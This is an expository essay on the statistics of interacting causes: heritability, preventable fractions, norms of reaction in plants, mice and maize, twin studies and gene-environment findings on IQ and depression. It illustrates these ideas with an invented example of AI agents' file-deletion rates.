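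The comparison supports Sesardic's point that a finding limited to one population can still be causal, since the preschool's effect could also differ elsewhere. But the preschool was a designed program that could be offered to other children, whereas a genetic score adds up thousands of small differences that nobody can give to another group. Madole and Harden accept that people can't use such findings to change genes across a population, and would use them to look for steps between gene and outcome that can be changed. Comparisons of commercial AI models are somewhere in between, because a developer can retrain a model, but the gap between two companies' models comes from many differences at once.

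The main weakness of an average is that opposite effects cancel. Telling the agent not to ask adds 8 deletions with Model A and removes 8 with Model C, which goes from 12 to 4. An operator whose deployments were split evenly between the two would measure an average effect of zero, although the instruction changes what both models do. An average also holds only for the population it was taken from, though this is less of a drawback if that is the only population of interest. In a commentary on Madole and Harden, Bourrat argues that local causes are sometimes more useful than ones that generalize. An operator deciding about its own product should prefer an average over its own users to one over all operators' users.

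Lu and Bourrat show that a variance share is also an average. They imagine plants of two genotypes in three environments and use structural causal modeling, a method that specifies which variables cause which and calculates what would happen if someone fixed one of them. When the causes are additive, heritability in their example is 60%, and giving every plant the same genotype would remove 60% of the variance, whichever genotype it is. When the causes interact, giving every plant the first genotype would remove 66.4% of the variance, but giving every plant the second would remove only 34.2%. Heritability is the average of the two, 50.3%.

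The mean of 66.4% and 34.2% is 50.3%, which is the heritability. As long as genotypes and environments are uncorrelated, heritability is the expected reduction in variance if we picked one genotype at random, weighted by how common each one is, and gave it to every plant. The instruction's 41% share of the variance in the last section is the same kind of average. The variance would fall by 95% if every user made the plain request and rise by 14% if every user told the agent not to ask. An operator would not choose between those two at random, so the 41% does not predict the effect of the operator's choice.

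Lu and Bourrat doubt that the average is useful, and conclude that when causes interact, heritability alone can't show how important genes are. They prefer to state each reduction in variance separately and say which genotype produces it. When genes and environments are also correlated, the size of the reduction depends on why they are correlated, though only slightly in their example. Giving every plant the first genotype removes about 62% of the variance if genotypes influence which environment a plant ends up in, and about 61% if they don't (the paper prints 51.4%).

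### The preventable fraction

Epidemiologists often ask how many cases of a disease would not have happened without a particular exposure. Kenneth Rothman published the model behind much of this work in 1976. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) compare each way of getting a disease to a pie whose slices are causes. The disease occurs when all the slices of any one pie are present, and every slice in a pie is needed. One cause can be a slice in several pies. A smoker who never gets lung cancer may be missing the other slices.

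Schwartz (2006), in *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction*, applies this to phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a genetic variant and phenylalanine in the diet. Nearly everyone eats phenylalanine, which is in most foods with protein, so who becomes ill depends on the variant. Doctors nevertheless prevent most of the harm by changing the diet. Removing either cause would prevent nearly all cases, so each has a preventable fraction close to 100%.

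In the worst cell of the invented table, Model B deletes 50 files when told not to ask. Replacing that instruction with a plain request would prevent 40 of these deletions, and so would replacing Model B with Model A. The preventable fraction is 80% for the instruction and 80% for training, which add up to 160%. Changing both would prevent 48 deletions, or 96%.

The total is more than 100% because many of the deletions need both causes, and we count those once for each cause. We can estimate how many there are by assuming that Model B and the instruction never prevent a deletion that would otherwise have happened. The agent deletes the file in 2 runs per 100 regardless. Model B alone would cause a deletion in 8 other runs, and so would the instruction alone. If these are different runs, one cause is enough in 16 of the 48 extra deletions, and the remaining 32 need both. If they are the same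 8 runs, 40 need both. The interaction of 32 is therefore the smallest possible number of deletions that needed both causes. Schwartz attributes this complication to redundancy, meaning cases in which either cause would be enough on its own.

The same arithmetic applies to smoking and asbestos. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a hypothetical group with 35 cases of disease, 21 of which need both exposures and 9 of which come from smoking without asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86%) and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, though the paper prints 61%), so the two fractions add up to 157%.

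People often expect such figures to add up to 100%. The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger discusses a well-known example, a 1981 report by Richard Doll and Richard Peto on the avoidable causes of cancer. She writes that if a disease has multiple causes, the sum must be more than 100%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a related mistake about breast cancer. Studies had found that the main known risk factors account for about 25% of cases, and some readers inferred that the other 75% must have unknown causes. Unknown causes could account for nearly 100%, because many of the cases involving a known risk factor may also need an unknown one.

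Some totals are too high for a simpler reason, which is that a standard formula treats everyone without a given exposure as unexposed, including people who have a different one. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* supposes that 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30% have another that triples it, and nobody has both. The formula gives preventable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54%, although removing both exposures would prevent only 44% of cases. The article concludes that the fractions fail to add up even when nobody has both exposures. But counting the cases directly gives fractions that do add up. For every 100 cases that would occur with no exposures there are 180, of which 20 come from the first exposure and 60 from the second. These are 11% and 33% of all cases, which add up to 44%.

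The preventable fraction is the difference a cause makes divided by the actual level of the effect, so it needs no more data than the difference itself. It is the right number for deciding what to fix, but it can mislead people who are assigning responsibility. According to Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, people in lawsuits have read the fraction as the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. But an exposure can help cause an illness that something else would have caused anyway. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. The preventable fraction counts only excess cases.

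Lu and Bourrat's formula has a similar problem. One of their plants is 20 units tall and would have been 10 with the other genotype, and they say that its genotype determines 50% of its height. If a plant in the same environment has the other genotype, the formula implies that its genotype determines −100% of its height, because it is 10 units tall and would have been 20 with the first genotype. Since the percentage can be negative, it isn't a share of the plant's height.

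### Range and constancy of sign

An analyst can also report the smallest and largest differences a cause makes and whether they all have the same sign. In the example, the instruction always raises the number of deletions, by 8 to 40 per 100 runs. The sign is the same however common each model is, and whether we use differences, ratios or odds. The sign is often enough for a decision, since an operator who only wants fewer deletions can drop the instruction without knowing which model each customer uses.

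Effects do change sign, though, and a variance share would not reveal it. Northcott imagines a farmer who gets 4 units per plant from old plants in an old greenhouse. A new greenhouse alone would raise the yield to 6, and new plants alone would raise it to 8, but both together would lower it to 2. The new plants are 4 units better in the old greenhouse and 4 units worse in the new one. Their average effect is zero, so an analysis of variance gives them no share, while the greenhouse gets a positive share. Northcott says that a farmer who followed this method and had money for one improvement would therefore buy the greenhouse, when the plants are clearly the better purchase.

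That is a little unfair, because the same averages show a yield of 6 in old greenhouses and 4 in new ones, and nobody who saw them would pay for the new greenhouse. Northcott grants that no farmer would follow the advice blindly. But his example exposes a weakness in variance shares, which are calculated from squared differences and so don't show whether a cause raises or lowers the yield.

To know that an effect always has the same sign, we have to test every combination that matters. In Lu and Bourrat's interacting example, the second genotype is 22 units taller than the first in one environment, 10 units taller in another and 2 units shorter in a third. A grower who tried only the first two environments would conclude that the second genotype is always taller. If we added Model C to the invented table, the instruction would no longer always raise the rate. Testing more cases can't narrow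 a range but can widen it, so a careful study with many models and prompts may make a cause look less predictable than a careless one with a few.

Even if a cause always changes the rate in the same direction, it may have opposite effects in different runs. If the instruction raises Model A's rate from 2 to 10, it may have caused 8 deletions and prevented none, or caused 10 and prevented 2. To estimate how many deletions needed both causes, we had to assume that the instruction never prevents a deletion, and comparing rates can't confirm that.

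### Specificity

The measures so far concern how common one outcome is, but instructions can also steer an agent toward any of a vast number of outcomes. The philosopher James Woodward compares a radio's on/off switch with its tuning dial. Both affect what we hear, but the dial selects among many stations, while the switch selects only between sound and silence. Woodward calls a cause that works like the dial more **specific** than one that works like the switch.

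The philosopher of biology Kenneth Waters used a similar idea to explain why DNA has a special role. A cell needs both DNA and the enzyme that copies it into RNA, but in a simple cell the enzyme molecules are all alike, so differences among the RNA molecules come from differences in the DNA. As Lu and Bourrat summarize his distinction, an actual difference maker varies in the population and produces variation in the effect, while a potential difference maker would change the effect if it varied, whether or not it does.

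Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed a way to measure specificity, using a quantity called mutual information:

$$I(\hat{C};E) = \sum_{c} p(\hat{c}) \sum_{e} p(e \mid \hat{c}) \,\log_2 \frac{p(e \mid \hat{c})}{p(e)}.$$

The hat over the cause means that somebody set its value, as in an experiment. The result is the average number of bits we learn about the outcome from knowing which value was set. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If we give the order not to ask in a random half of runs, knowing whether a run got the order gives us about 0.02 bits about the outcome with Model A and 0.15 bits with Model B.

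Those numbers are small because the only outcomes in the table are deleting and not deleting. Suppose instead that a folder holds 64 files, users are equally likely to name any of them, and the agent always deletes the one they name. The user's words now give 6 bits of information about which file is deleted, because 64 must be halved six times to reach one. The operator's choice between Model A and Model B gives no information about which file is deleted, and at most one bit about whether the agent asks first. By this measure the user has far more control over the result.

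A user can control which file an agent deletes only because training made the agent able to follow such requests. The user's words also look more specific than the training partly because users vary their words all the time, while most operators choose among a few models. If a developer trained 64 models that each always deleted a different file, the choice of model could also carry 6 bits of information about which file is deleted. If every user happened to name the same file, the actual information in their words would be zero, even though other words would have led to a different file. Measured specificity therefore depends heavily on which states of the cause the analyst includes and how often each occurs.

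It also matters that someone sets the cause rather than just observing it. In the deployments from the last section, most users of Model B gave the instruction not to ask, and most users of Model A didn't. In those records, the instruction gives about 0.17 bits of information about whether the file gets deleted. If we assigned the instruction at random to an equal mix of the two models, it would give about 0.08 bits. The figure is higher in the records because there the instruction is also evidence of which model was running.

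Mutual information needs far more data than the other measures, because we have to know the probability of every outcome for every state of the cause. It also doesn't show whether a cause increases or decreases an effect, or how much the effect matters. An instruction that halved the deletions could score as high as one that doubled them, and choosing which of 64 empty files to delete scores the same as choosing which of 64 patients' records to delete.

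### Reporting the joint part separately

The last option is to divide the effect but leave the part that needs both causes undivided. Starting from Model A with a plain request, the worst cell has 48 extra deletions:

$$50 - 2 = 8 + 8 + 32.$$

Each change alone adds 8 deletions, and the remaining 32 are the interaction calculated earlier. Splitting the interaction equally gives training and the instruction 24 deletions each. No number of further runs could show that 16 of the 32 belong to either one, so the equal split is a convention.

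The size of the joint part depends on the scale, so researchers who don't state which scale they use can disagree about the same data. Schwartz recounts a 1978 dispute over a study of depression by George Brown and Tirril Harris, who used an additive scale and found an interaction between stressful life events and problems with intimacy. Christopher Tennant and Paul Bebbington used a multiplicative scale and found none. Schwartz favors the additive scale for counting how many cases needed both causes, with allowance for redundancy.

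The reference point matters just as much. If we start from Model B with the order not to ask, changing either the model or the instruction alone makes a difference of 40 deletions instead of 8. The interaction is still 32, but we now subtract it, because 40 plus 40 is more than the 48 deletions that changing both would prevent.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele worked out a four-part version for cases in which one cause also affects the other. Suppose Model B's developer recommends in the user guide that people give the order not to ask, so 80% of Model B's users give it, compared with 20% of Model A's. Switching from Model A to Model B then raises the average number of deletions from 3.6 to 42, an increase of 38.4. The next table divides that increase using the formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, with each of the two instructions in turn as the reference.

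| Part of the increase | Reference: plain request | Reference: told not to ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled direct effect**: switching models while every user gives the reference instruction | 8 | 40 |
| **Reference interaction**: correction for what Model A's users say already | 6.4 | −25.6 |
| **Mediated interaction**: the switch changes what users say, and Model B reacts to it more strongly | 19.2 | 19.2 |
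| **Pure indirect effect**: the switch changes what users say, and this matters even with Model A | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Total | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the mediated interaction can carry important information, though they say analysts often treat it as a nuisance. Here it is half of the total. The developer could remove it and the pure indirect effect without retraining, by rewriting the user guide so that Model B's users gave the order no more often than Model A's.

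The first two rows show the weakness of the method, which is that its results depend on the choice of reference. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of VanderWeele's book, mentions that we can combine these parts into a "portion attributable to interaction". In the example, for the same models and users, the two interaction terms make up 67% of the total if the reference is the plain request and −17% if it is the order not to ask. The method also assumes that both factors cause the outcome, and *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* points out that it does not cover factors that only mark groups in which an effect is larger, as hair color did in the drug example.

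The simplest remedy is to publish the rates. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical studies, describes a table layout that shows the separate and joint effects of two exposures. Its example is the risk of blood clots in women who take oral contraceptives, carry a genetic variant called factor V Leiden, or both. For the agents, such a table would contain the rates 2, 10, 10 and 50. Readers could then calculate the difference made, the preventable fraction or the joint part from whichever starting point they need. If they also know how common each model is, they can calculate the average effect.

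## Experiments that raise known genotypes in several environments

Lewontin held that nobody can predict how a change of environment would affect a population without knowing its norms of reaction. To measure a norm of reaction, an experimenter needs many copies of the same genotype, because each organism grows up only once. Botanists can cut a plant into pieces and root each piece in a different garden. Animal breeders can mate brothers with sisters for twenty generations or more, until the members of a strain are almost genetically identical. In a **crossed experiment**, the experimenter then raises copies of every genotype in every environment.

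### Norms that cross

The botanists Jens Clausen, David Keck and William Hiesey (1940) planted pieces of the same individual plants in three Californian gardens, at Stanford (near sea level), Mather (about 1,400 meters) and Timberline (about 3,000 meters). One of their species was sticky cinquefoil, which grows from the coast to the high Sierra Nevada. Coastal plants did well at Stanford but usually died at Timberline. Plants from the high mountains survived and flowered at Timberline but stayed small at Stanford, so which kind did better depended on the altitude.

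Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky (1944) ran a similar experiment with one measured factor, temperature. They bred lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* so that each carried two copies of one chromosome from a wild fly, and compared how well the lines survived at three temperatures. The ranking of the lines changed with temperature, so a line could be among the better survivors at one temperature and among the worse at another. According to Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, most of Lewontin's norm-of-reaction diagrams were schematic, but one plotted real data on fruit fly survival against temperature.

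Differences in behavior between genotypes can also reverse when the environment changes. Wahlsten (1994), in *The Intelligence of Heritability*, describes two separate studies of fighting in the same two inbred strains of mice, by John Paul Scott and Benson Ginsburg in the early 1940s. Scott found that C57BL mice never attacked, while C3H mice usually started a fight, and he named the strains "pacifist" and "aggressor". In Ginsburg's laboratory, C57BL mice always defeated C3H mice. Ginsburg later traced the reversal to small differences in how people handled the mice before weaning.

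That comparison between two laboratories was accidental, but Leendert Mos ran a planned experiment in 1969. He gave two inbred mouse strains four treatments shortly after weaning and tested them several weeks later. The strains responded differently to the treatments on 18 of 19 measures of behavior.

### Norms that spread apart and close again

In other experiments one genotype never does clearly worse than the other, but the size of the gap between them depends on the environment. The best-known is from McGill University, where researchers had bred one line of rats for good maze learning and another for poor. R. M. Cooper and John Zubek (1958) raised young rats from both lines either in bare cages or in cages full of ramps, tunnels, swings and other objects. They counted each rat's errors in a standard set of mazes and compared the counts with those of rats from ordinary laboratory cages.

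| Mean errors | Restricted | Normal | Enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bright line** | 169.7 | 117.0 | 111.2 |
| **Dull line** | 169.5 | 164.0 | 119.7 |

In normal cages, the bright rats made 47 fewer errors than the dull rats. The gap was 8.5 errors in enriched cages and disappeared in restricted ones. Bright rats made about 53 fewer errors in normal cages than in restricted ones, while dull rats made about 6 fewer. Bright rats made about 6 fewer errors in enriched cages than in normal ones, while dull rats made about 44 fewer. So which improvement in housing matters more depends on the line of rats.

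No change of scale would make these averages additive. If the lines are equal in restricted cages, additivity requires them to be equal in normal cages too, and no order-preserving scale can turn 117 and 164 into the same number. This conclusion assumes that the maze scores are a fair measure at both ends of the range. Cooper and Zubek considered whether the problems were too easy to separate the enriched rats. If bare cages also pushed both lines close to the worst score the test allowed, the test could have missed real differences there.

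The most famous example of interaction between heredity and environment includes only 65 rats. The normal figures come from an earlier study by Hughes and Zubek, who tested the tenth generation of selective breeding, while Cooper and Zubek used the thirteenth, so the columns differ in more than cages. The standard test for interaction gives a P value of 0.054. If the two lines responded alike, chance would produce differences at least this uneven about 5.4% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

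Wahlsten also complains that many authors have misread the study as evidence for a "reaction range", the idea that genotypes keep the same rank in every environment and differ only in how much they respond. Two lines in three kinds of cage can't establish such a rule, and Mos's mice are a counterexample.

### The same mice in three laboratories

John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek (1999) tried to keep the environment constant. They tested the same eight strains of mice on the same six behaviors in laboratories in Portland, Edmonton and Albany, with the same equipment and procedures, and matched the animals' ages and housing as closely as they could. The strains differed strongly on every behavior. MacKay and Anholt (2007) report that the laboratories also differed, and that strain and laboratory interacted on three measures: ordinary movement, the increase in movement after an injection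 of cocaine, and performance in the elevated plus maze, a test of anxiety.

In a later paper for the National Academies, Crabbe concluded that such interactions occur even when nobody can identify which feature of the environment is responsible. This is a problem for anyone who studies a mutant strain in one laboratory and expects the result to hold in another.

Strain differences can still be stable enough to study. Wahlsten and colleagues later compared strains across laboratories and with data from earlier decades. According to MacKay and Anholt, differences between strains largely held up, and the interaction averaged 17% of the size of the main effects for movement and 18% for preference for alcohol. A **main effect** is the effect of one factor averaged over the states of the other. An experimenter who knew the strain could therefore predict a good deal about these two behaviors in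 any laboratory.

### How large the interaction is in maize

Plant breeders have far more data than mouse researchers. *Genotype-environment interaction for grain yield in maize (Zea mays L.)* reports a trial of 69 maize lines, where the lines accounted for 35% of the variation in yield, the environments for 25% and the interaction for 21%. *Assessment of genotype by environment and yield performance of tropical maize hybrids* reports a trial of 10 hybrids in 10 environments, with three replicates in each. The sum of squares, the quantity that an ANOVA divides up, was 161 for environments, 143 for hybrids and 145 for the interaction.

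Those raw totals exaggerate the interaction, because its total includes chance variation between plots from 81 independent comparisons. Correcting for this with the published figures gives a standard deviation of about 0.69 tons per hectare for the hybrids' average yields and about 0.66 for the interaction, where the overall mean yield is about 12. So if we predicted a hybrid's yield at one site by adding its average advantage and the site's to the overall mean, we would typically miss by almost as much as the hybrids' averages vary. A farmer who chose seed from the overall ranking could easily pick the wrong hybrid for a particular field.

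These variance shares apply only to the populations studied, but they show that interaction can be as large as the effect of genotype, even in a crop that breeders have good reason to make predictable.

### Why analysis of variance misses interactions

Three hundred maize plots were enough to detect that interaction easily, but most experiments on animals are smaller. In *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990), Wahlsten, like Lewontin before him, criticized researchers for treating heredity and environment as additive after finding no significant interaction. He compared several simple kinds of interaction and showed that ANOVA often fails to detect them, because it has much less **power** to detect an interaction than a main effect. Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when the effect is real.

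Suppose an experimenter divides $N$ animals equally among the four combinations of two genotypes and two environments, and that individual animals vary around their group's mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. We estimate the average effect of the environment by subtracting one mean of $N/2$ animals from another, which gives a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. We estimate the interaction as the difference between two differences, which involves four means of only $N/4$ animals each, so its standard error is $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, twice as large.

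Now let the environment change the outcome by $d_1$ in one genotype and $d_2$ in the other. The main effect is the average, $(d_1+d_2)/2$, and the interaction is the difference, $d_2-d_1$. Halving a standard error takes four times as many animals. To detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect, we therefore need to multiply the sample by

$$\left(\frac{d_1+d_2}{d_2-d_1}\right)^2.$$

| Effect in genotype 1 | Effect in genotype 2 | Animals needed for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
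|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 20 | 9 times |
| 10 | 30 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | the same number |
| −10 | 30 | a quarter |

The top row gives the rule of thumb explained in Gelman (2023), *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. An experiment of that kind with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for the interaction, so it will usually miss the interaction. The few interactions that reach significance will look more than three times as large as they are, because only a chance overestimate can be significant.

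The rest of the table compares norms of reaction that cross with norms that spread apart. If one genotype responds twice as strongly as another, which most people would call a large interaction, detecting the interaction takes nine times as many animals as detecting the main effect. If the environment helps one genotype and harms the other, the interaction can be easier to detect than the main effect. A set of experiments with no significant interactions is therefore fairly good evidence against strong reversals but poor evidence that the norms are parallel.

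Wahlsten's group wanted to know whether the environment a mother provides, before and after birth, affects inbred mice more than hybrid mice. They separated the two periods by transplanting ovaries between strains and giving newborn pups to foster mothers. The experiment took two years and 337 mice, an average of 21 per group. Some main effects were large, but the interactions were usually not statistically significant. Wahlsten then calculated how many mice they would have needed if the environment affected hybrids half as much as inbreds. For 90% power, 12 mice per group would have been enough to detect the difference between the two inbred strains, but they would have needed 80 per group to detect the interaction between genotype and the environment after birth.

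The psychologist Douglas Detterman replied in 1990 that researchers should not blame the method for its results. According to Wahlsten's summary, Detterman's side accepted the mathematics but argued that interactions are usually not significant in practice and can therefore be ignored. This does not answer the objection, because low power would also make real interactions non-significant. A finding of no interaction is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect an interaction of a size that matters. It is better to report the estimate with its margin of error, which shows how large an interaction could be and still be compatible with the data.

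Nick Martin offers another reply in *Gene-Environment Interaction and Twin Studies*. He argues that some interactions arise only because a measurement has a skewed distribution, and that a suitable transformation removes them. Wahlsten accepts that taking logarithms turns a multiplicative relationship into an additive one, but objects that this can hide useful information, as ratios did with the deleted files. Martin is right that an interaction that a transformation removes need not reveal anything special about how genes and environment work together.

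Experimenters can also gain statistical power by testing a narrower question. In the rat study, the standard test looks for any departure from additivity. Wahlsten obtained the original data from Cooper and tested the specific prediction that the gap between the lines would be larger in normal cages than in the other two. The P value fell from 0.054 to 0.009, or about 0.018 if the test also allows for a smaller gap in normal cages. His reason for the prediction was that the breeders had selected the lines in normal cages. But the results had been famous for decades when he made it, and Gelman warns that researchers whose main effect fails can usually find some interaction to report. A narrow test is most convincing when the researcher chooses it before seeing the data.

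### Combinations that nobody has tested

A crossed experiment measures how each genotype responds to a change of environment, so Cooper and Zubek could see that better cages helped the two lines unequally, without having to assume anything about the response. But a norm of reaction covers only the genotypes and environments in the experiment. If they had used only restricted and normal cages, the gap between the lines would have grown from nothing to 47 errors, and a reader might have expected a still larger gap in enriched cages, where it actually shrank to 8.5.

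The environments in such experiments are also often bundles of conditions. Timberline is colder than Stanford, with a shorter growing season and different soil and light. Taylor argues that Lewontin's graphs make this too easy to forget because they place environments along a single continuous axis. When the difference between two varieties changes from one site to another, different genes may matter at each site, or the same genes may have a different influence. The trial doesn't show which of these happened, or which feature of the site was responsible. To identify that feature, researchers have to vary soil, temperature or water separately, as Dobzhansky and Spassky did with temperature.

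Even very large trials leave most combinations of genotype and environment untested. Lopez-Cruz, Aguate and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging data from the Genomes-to-Fields Initiative*, assembled 78,686 records of 4,372 hybrids grown in 136 environments in the United States, each a particular place in a particular year. Growing every hybrid once in every environment would take almost 595,000 plots, so the records cover at most 13% of the possible combinations. Returning to the same fields doesn't recreate the same environments. The researchers used a crop model to calculate 189 measures of the growing conditions in each trial, such as soil water and accumulated warmth, and about 60% of the variation in these measures came from differences in weather between years.

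Breeders can still make predictions for untested combinations if they know enough about what those combinations share with tested ones. Lopez-Cruz and colleagues combined the measures of growing conditions with genetic markers for each hybrid, and their models predicted flowering dates very accurately but grain yield only moderately well. Even measured drought did not affect yield consistently. Drought during the reproductive stages was associated with a loss of about 2.4 tons per hectare in northern trials but no significant loss in southern ones.

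## Heritability studies of human populations

Geneticists cannot make copies of a person and raise them in different homes, so they cannot observe anyone's norm of reaction. Instead, they study existing families, comparing how similar people are in a trait with how much DNA they share. From this they estimate how much of the trait's variation is associated with genetic differences.

### Estimates from twins and from genomes

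Identical twins carry the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. The classic twin method splits the variance of a trait into three shares: $A$ for genes, $C$ for the environment that twins have in common, such as their home, and $E$ for everything else. The correlation between twins is then $A + C$ for identical pairs and $\tfrac{1}{2}A + C$ for fraternal pairs. Subtracting one from the other removes $C$, and doubling the result gives

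$$A = 2(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}}).$$

If identical twins correlate at 0.70 and fraternal twins at 0.45, the heritability is 50%. The shared environment gets 20% and everything else 30%.

The formula assumes that identical twins' environments are no more similar than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. It also assumes that genotypes and environments are uncorrelated and additive, which the twin correlations can't test. Suppose that genes account for 30% of the variance, the shared environment for 20%, and the interaction between them for another 20%. Identical twins have the same genes and the same home, so they share all of the interaction and correlate at 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70. Fraternal twins share half of the genetic part and half of the interaction, so they correlate at 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.45. These are the same correlations as before, so the formula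 again attributes 50% of the variance to genes. An interaction between genes and something only one twin experienced, such as an illness, would be counted in $E$ instead.

The method also assumes that the effects of genes are additive. A person inherits two copies of most genes, and if one copy masks the other, part of the genetic variance comes from their interaction, which geneticists call dominance ($D$). Hussain (2025) shows in *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* that the formula then gives $A + 1\tfrac{1}{2}D$. No statistical method can separate the two terms using these correlations alone, and the standard models attribute as much variance as possible to $A$.

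Genome-wide studies estimate heritability without twins. Researchers read the DNA of many people who are not close relatives and check whether pairs who share slightly more variants are also slightly more alike in a trait. Their model assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, and adds these effects up. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the whole genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic records from British volunteers. Heritability averaged 28% across 34 traits, ranging from 7.5% for number of children to 71% for height.

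Hussain compares results for height and for body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height.

| Who is compared | Height | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and fraternal twins | about 80% | about 70% |
| Siblings who by chance share more or less DNA | about 75% | about 55% |
| Whole genomes of unrelated people | about 70% | about 30% |

The three figures for height nearly agree, but those for BMI do not. Comparisons of siblings pick up interactions among genes, which unrelated people seldom share, so Hussain suspects that much of the genetic variance in BMI is not additive. Siblings also grow up together, so the gap between the BMI figures could include interactions between genes and the family environment.

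### A heritable condition that diet can change

A high heritability doesn't show that a trait is hard to change. The standard example is phenylketonuria, which requires both a genetic variant and phenylalanine in the diet, and causes severe intellectual disability if untreated. Suppose one baby in 10,000 inherits the variant from both parents and everyone eats an ordinary diet. Differences in genotype then account for all the variation in who becomes ill, so the heritability is 100%.

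If doctors test all newborns and put 99% of the babies with the genotype on a diet low in phenylalanine, the disease occurs in one person in a million, so the variance in who has it is about $10^{-6}$. The genotype now raises the risk by only 0.01, so its variance is about $0.0001 \times 0.01^2 = 10^{-8}$. Heritability drops from 100% to about 1%, although nobody's genes have changed and every remaining case still requires the genotype. The original 100% described a population in which nobody ate the special diet, so it gave no information about the diet's effect.

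Jensen's 1969 article put the heritability of IQ at about 80%. He used that figure to help explain the disappointing results of preschool programs and to support his hypothesis about the gap between the average scores of Black and white Americans. As Shen and Feldman (2022) recount in *Diversity and its causes*, Lewontin answered in 1970 that the heritability within two populations has "no logical or empirical relation" to the cause of the difference between them.

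Lewontin gave two examples with plants. In the first, two populations differ genetically, but each is so inbred that its members are genetically alike. Heritability is zero within each population, yet the difference between their averages is entirely genetic. In the second, all the variation within each population is genetic, so heritability is 100%, but the difference between the averages is entirely environmental. A gardener could produce the second case by sowing mixed seed from one bag in two trays of uniform soil and leaving a nutrient out of one tray.

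The argument works without interaction, since the missing nutrient might stunt every plant by the same 5 cm. High heritability within two groups makes it less likely that the ordinary environmental differences within them could explain a large gap between them. But a disadvantage that everyone in one group shares adds nothing to the variance within that group, so a heritability study can't detect it.

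### IQ and family income

Twin researchers can look for interaction by measuring some feature of the environment and estimating heritability at each level of it. Eric Turkheimer and colleagues did this for IQ in *Socioeconomic status modifies heritability of IQ in young children* (2003). They studied American twins aged 7, many from families near or below the poverty line, and ranked the families by socioeconomic status. In the poorest families, their models attributed 60% of the variance to the shared environment and almost none to genes. In affluent families, the result was nearly the reverse. Education Week (2003) reported heritabilities of 0.1 for the poorest families and 0.72 for the affluent ones.

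This looks like the pattern in the McGill rats, whose two lines differed in normal cages but not in bare ones. But heritability is a share of total variance, so it can also be lower because environmental variance is greater. If genes produce a variance of 50 in both rich and poor families, while environments produce 50 among the rich and 150 among the poor, heritability is 50% for the rich and 25% for the poor. *Socioeconomic Status (SES) and Children's Intelligence (IQ)* (Hanscombe, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2012) reported something like this in 8,716 pairs of British twins. Family status changed the size of the environmental effect on IQ, but not the genetic one.

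Elliot Tucker-Drob and Timothy Bates combined the available studies in *Large Cross-National Differences in Gene × Socioeconomic Status Interaction on Intelligence* (2016). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Poverty Dampens Genetic Influence on IQ, in the US*, they had 14 studies and 24,926 pairs of twins and siblings. In the United States, genetic influence on intelligence increased moderately with family socioeconomic status. In Western Europe and Australia, the effect was zero or reversed, with some sign of a reversal in the Dutch data.

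Some readers took this as a refutation of the 2003 result, the largest in the collection. Turkheimer replied in *The Tucker-Drob Bates Meta-analysis* that the result was not an extreme outlier, and that the American average stayed above zero when Tucker-Drob and Bates left it out. He was right, but the average was also smaller than his original estimate.

Tucker-Drob and Bates suggested that health care and welfare in Western Europe and Australia protect poor children from much of the harm that poverty does in the United States. If so, the interaction between genes and family status depends on national policy. Nobody has tested this directly, and other results don't fit a simple division between the United States and everywhere else. *Does the heritability of cognitive abilities vary as a function of parental education?* (2018) mentions a study of Norwegian conscripts that found a meaningful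 interaction between genes and parents' education. *Aetiologies of basic biliteracy difficulties in Hong Kong Chinese children* (2025) reports that in Hong Kong, higher family status went with more genetic influence on whether a child read well in two languages, but less on whether a child had reading difficulties.

### A serotonin gene and stress

Twin studies treat all of a person's genes together, so they can't show which ones respond to an environment. Many researchers have therefore tested single genes chosen for their known biology. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful life events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried the short version of a stretch of DNA near the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. By July 2018 other papers had cited the report more than 8,000 times.

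The studies that followed were mostly small, although detecting an interaction takes a larger sample than detecting a main effect. A review of 103 such studies from 2000 to 2009 found that the median sample was 345 people, and that 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones. Journals were evidently publishing positive results and leaving out many others.

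In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that researchers had repeatedly linked to depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They preregistered their main analyses, tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, including childhood abuse and recent trauma, and tested for interaction on both additive and multiplicative scales. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants affected depression, alone or in combination with adversity. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

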